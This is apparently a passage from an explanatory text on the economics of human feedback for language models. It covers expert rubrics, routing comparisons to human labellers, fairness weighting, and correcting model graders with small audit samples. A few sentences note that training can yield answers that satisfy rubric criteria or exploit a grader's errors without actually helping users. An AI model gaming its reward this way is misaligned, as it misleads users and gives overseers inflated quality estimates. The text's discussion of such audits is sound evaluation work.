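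Expert labels are a much bigger expense for a small developer. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters improved an open model for work in law, tax and journalism. The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, which would buy 4,500 expert judgements at $100 each. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, computing, vendors and expert pay, but the company doesn't say how much the experts received. It had them work on subjects where it had little training data, since another example there should improve the model more.

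This spending buys professional knowledge. No company can sell a developer the fact that one clinic in Leeds puts the day first in dates, or that a bride's brother can't bear to hear about his first marriage. Users know these things, and the market price of a lawyer is a poor guide to what users' corrections are worth.

### One rubric for many answers

An expert's hour goes further if a model can reuse the result. One way is to write a rubric, which resembles Anthropic's written principles but is usually specific to one question or type of question. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can refuse her a flat because she has a guide dog. A civil rights attorney could write this rubric:

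- The answer explains that a no-pets rule normally doesn't settle the matter: 4 points.
- It gives the deadline for making a complaint: 3 points.
- It suggests getting the refusal in writing: 2 points.
- It invents a court case: minus 5 points.

A model checks each attempt against the criteria, so the attorney doesn't have to read it. An attempt that meets the first and third criteria gets 6 of 9 points, a reward of 0.67. If it also invents a court case, it gets 1 point, a reward of 0.11. Training can then favour the better of two attempts that a pass-or-fail grade would have treated the same.

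At $400 an hour, an attorney's 15-minute judgement costs $100, and a rubric that takes five hours to write costs $2,000. Five hours is a reasonable assumption for a hard question, since the business experts behind *EuroExec* spent about that long on each of their questions. The rubric costs as much as 20 judgements, so it saves money from the 21st attempt onward. If a model uses it to grade 10,000 attempts, the attorney's work costs 20 cents per attempt, and computing is extra.

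The cost of 20 cents per attempt depends on how often training returns to the same question. If the model makes 16 attempts at each question and goes through the whole set ten times, the rubric covers only 160 attempts, at $12.50 each, which is still an eighth of the price of a judgement. A rubric for all housing questions would cover far more attempts, but it would be too general to show which deadline or law matters in a particular case, and training with general lists of criteria has worked less well than training with specific ones.

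Each version of a rubric also contains only what the attorney knew when she wrote it. She can't list a mistake that no model has made yet, and training will produce answers that meet the criteria without helping the tenant, for example by reciting a deadline that applies in another state. The developer therefore has to pay her periodically to read new answers and revise the list. A rubric suits the guide-dog question because nearly every tenant who asks it needs the same points. The wedding speech would need its own rubric, so the bridegroom's sister would do better to correct the speech itself.

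### Sending people the comparisons where they help most

A developer who wants human labels on individual answers can still save money by choosing which ones people see. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues proposed using a predictor to estimate where a human label would improve the reward model most. People label those comparisons and a model labels the rest, an approach called routing.

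The comparisons on which the model is least certain aren't always the best ones to send. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and enough money for 200 human labels. They fall into three groups, with invented figures for how often a label is right:

| Comparisons | Number | Model's labels right | People's labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 95% | 95% |
| Needing professional knowledge | 200 | 60% | 95% |
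| Almost a tie | 100 | 50% | 50% |

If the model labels everything, 835 labels are right on average. Sending people a random 200 comparisons raises this only to 849, because most of them are easy. Sending the 200 on which the model is least certain gives 870, because half of them are near-ties, where people do no better than the model. Sending the 200 that need professional knowledge gives 905. With the same number of human labels, a good predictor therefore adds 70 right answers, five times the 14 added by random selection.

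The difficulty is that the predictor has to estimate the benefit of a label before anyone has supplied it. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do this by consulting other models. Let p be the probability that the labelling model gives to a user preferring answer A, and let μ be the average probability from three other models. If μ is right, the expected squared error of the model's label is

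s = μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p².

A human label would remove that error. If the labelling model gives A a probability of 90% and the other models average 30%, s is 0.57. If all the models give 50%, s is 0.25. A confident answer that conflicts with the other models' estimates therefore takes priority for human labelling over one where all the models are uncertain.

Now suppose the receptionist's request doesn't mention Leeds, and every model gives the month-first program 90%. Then s is 0.09, and her comparison goes near the back of the queue. The actual error is 0.81, because she prefers the other program. Routing that relies on models judging each other tends to miss mistakes that come from a shared assumption, and only a person with the facts can correct those.

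### Whose preferences get the budget

Spending human labels where they reduce the most error overall can leave some people badly served. Ding and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum. Their method therefore multiplies s by two further numbers. The first is a weight for users who matter especially to the product, such as pupils who want hints instead of answers from a tutoring assistant. The second grows as the training labels represent a user less accurately:

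priority = s × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

Here w is the user's weight, and U is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for that user. The developer chooses ρ. At ρ = 1 the last factor is always 1, so priority depends only on the error and the weight. At ρ = −5, the value in the main experiments, an equally useful label for a user with U = 0.6 gets about 4.2 times the priority of one for a user with U = 0.9. After each choice, the method updates U for that user, so no user keeps top priority for long.

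The experiments used written profiles of imaginary people from several parts of the world. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model guessed from each profile which of two answers the person would prefer. The method then replaced the model's guesses with true labels for 20% of the comparisons. Training on this mixture closed 75–86% of the gap between training on guesses alone and on true labels alone. The resulting model predicted preferences better than one trained on the same number of comparisons picked at random or by the model's uncertainty.

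The "human" labels in these training runs came from a synthetic dataset. They show how well the budget could work if people answered perfectly, but real people contradict themselves and sometimes ask a chat model to answer for them. Each imaginary person came with a profile, which the method needs to make its guesses. A developer who knows nothing about a user can't tell when the labels represent her badly.

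The formula makes explicit a choice that developers otherwise make by accident. A company that hires annotators wherever they are cheapest is also deciding whose preferences its model will learn, without setting values for w or ρ.

### Correcting a model grader with a small human sample

With rubrics and routing, models still grade most of the answers, and people can check how far to trust them. Suppose a model grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers about housing law. Attorneys check 200 of them, chosen at random, with these results:

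| | Attorneys pass | Attorneys fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 132 | 28 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 32 |

The grader passed 160 of the 200, or 80%, and the attorneys passed 140, or 70%. The corrected pass rate for all 10,000 answers is the grader's overall rate plus the difference between the two in the sample:

80% + (70% − 80%) = 70%.

The correction uses the difference between the grader's and the attorneys' pass rates because a random sample may happen to be easier than the full set. If the grader had passed 83% of the sample and the attorneys 73%, the difference would still be 10 points, and the corrected rate would still be 70%. Using the attorneys' pass rate alone would have given an estimate of 73%.

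The two disagreed on 36 of the 200 answers, or 18%. If each disagreement counts as +1 or −1 and each agreement as 0, the variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.17 / 200) = 5.7 points.

The true rate probably lies between 64% and 76%. Checking 200 answers at $100 each costs $20,000, compared with $1 million for checking all 10,000. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many checks and cost $80,000.

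This grader improves the estimate surprisingly little. The attorneys' 200 judgements alone would have given a margin of 6.4 points, so the grader's 10,000 grades save the developer only about 47 checks. A grader that was just as lenient but disagreed with the attorneys on only 10% of answers would reduce the margin to 4.2 points, which attorneys alone would need about 467 checks to achieve. A small human sample is most useful when the grader already follows human judgement closely.

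Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. Ding and colleagues used a version of it to correct a model's predictions of people's preferences. The correction improved results for the people whose preferences the model predicted worst, but left the average result about the same.

The sample has to be random, but routing selects the answers that seem hardest to grade. If the attorneys check only those answers, they will disagree with the grader more often than they would on a random sample, and the correction will be too large. A developer who wants to use the same checks for both routing and correction has to record how likely each answer was to be chosen and weight it accordingly.

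Subtracting 10 points from every answer's score would correct the average but leave the differences between answers, and so the training, unchanged. The 28 answers that the grader wrongly passed are more useful for training. If most of them give the wrong deadline, the attorney can tighten the deadline criterion in the rubric. The developer then needs a new sample, because the old one measured the grader's errors under the old rubric. The developer also needs a new sample after further training, which gives the model more chances to exploit the grader's remaining errors.

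### Errors that a sample misses

A small sample usually misses rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 gives advice that could get a tenant evicted, the 10,000 answers contain about ten of them, but a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 checks, which cost $300,000. Even if the attorneys find no such answer among their 200, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 of the 10,000 answers. A developer can use a model to search for suspicious answers and send those to the attorneys, but this finds only the kinds of failure the model can detect.

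An average also hides errors that affect small groups of users. If 20 of the 200 answers went to tenants in one state, the margin of error for that state is about 18 points. The grader could be wrong about that state's law in a large share of cases without the sample clearly showing it.

The audit misses errors that the attorneys share with the grader. Suppose 20 of the 132 answers that both the attorneys and the grader passed are wrong but sound authoritative. The true pass rate is then 60%, but the audit's estimate is still 70%, give or take 6 points. More checks of the same kind would only shrink the margin around the wrong number. Having other attorneys recheck 30 of the 132 answers, with as much time and as many reference books as they want, would help more. Those 30 would almost certainly include at least one of the errors, though the attorneys would still have to recognise it.

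Checkers who use AI cause a similar problem. If a third of the attorneys' verdicts secretly come from the grading model, the sample's human pass rate rises to 73%, and the attorneys' disagreement with the model falls from 18% to 12%. The developer would report 73% with a margin of about 5 points, an estimate that looks more precise than before but is further from the truth.

A checker can also lack the same fact as the grader. If somebody in California audits the receptionist's date program and nothing in the request mentions Leeds, the program runs and the dates look right, so the checker and the grader both pass it. The audit records an agreement, and the error stays in the appointment list until the receptionist or a patient notices it.
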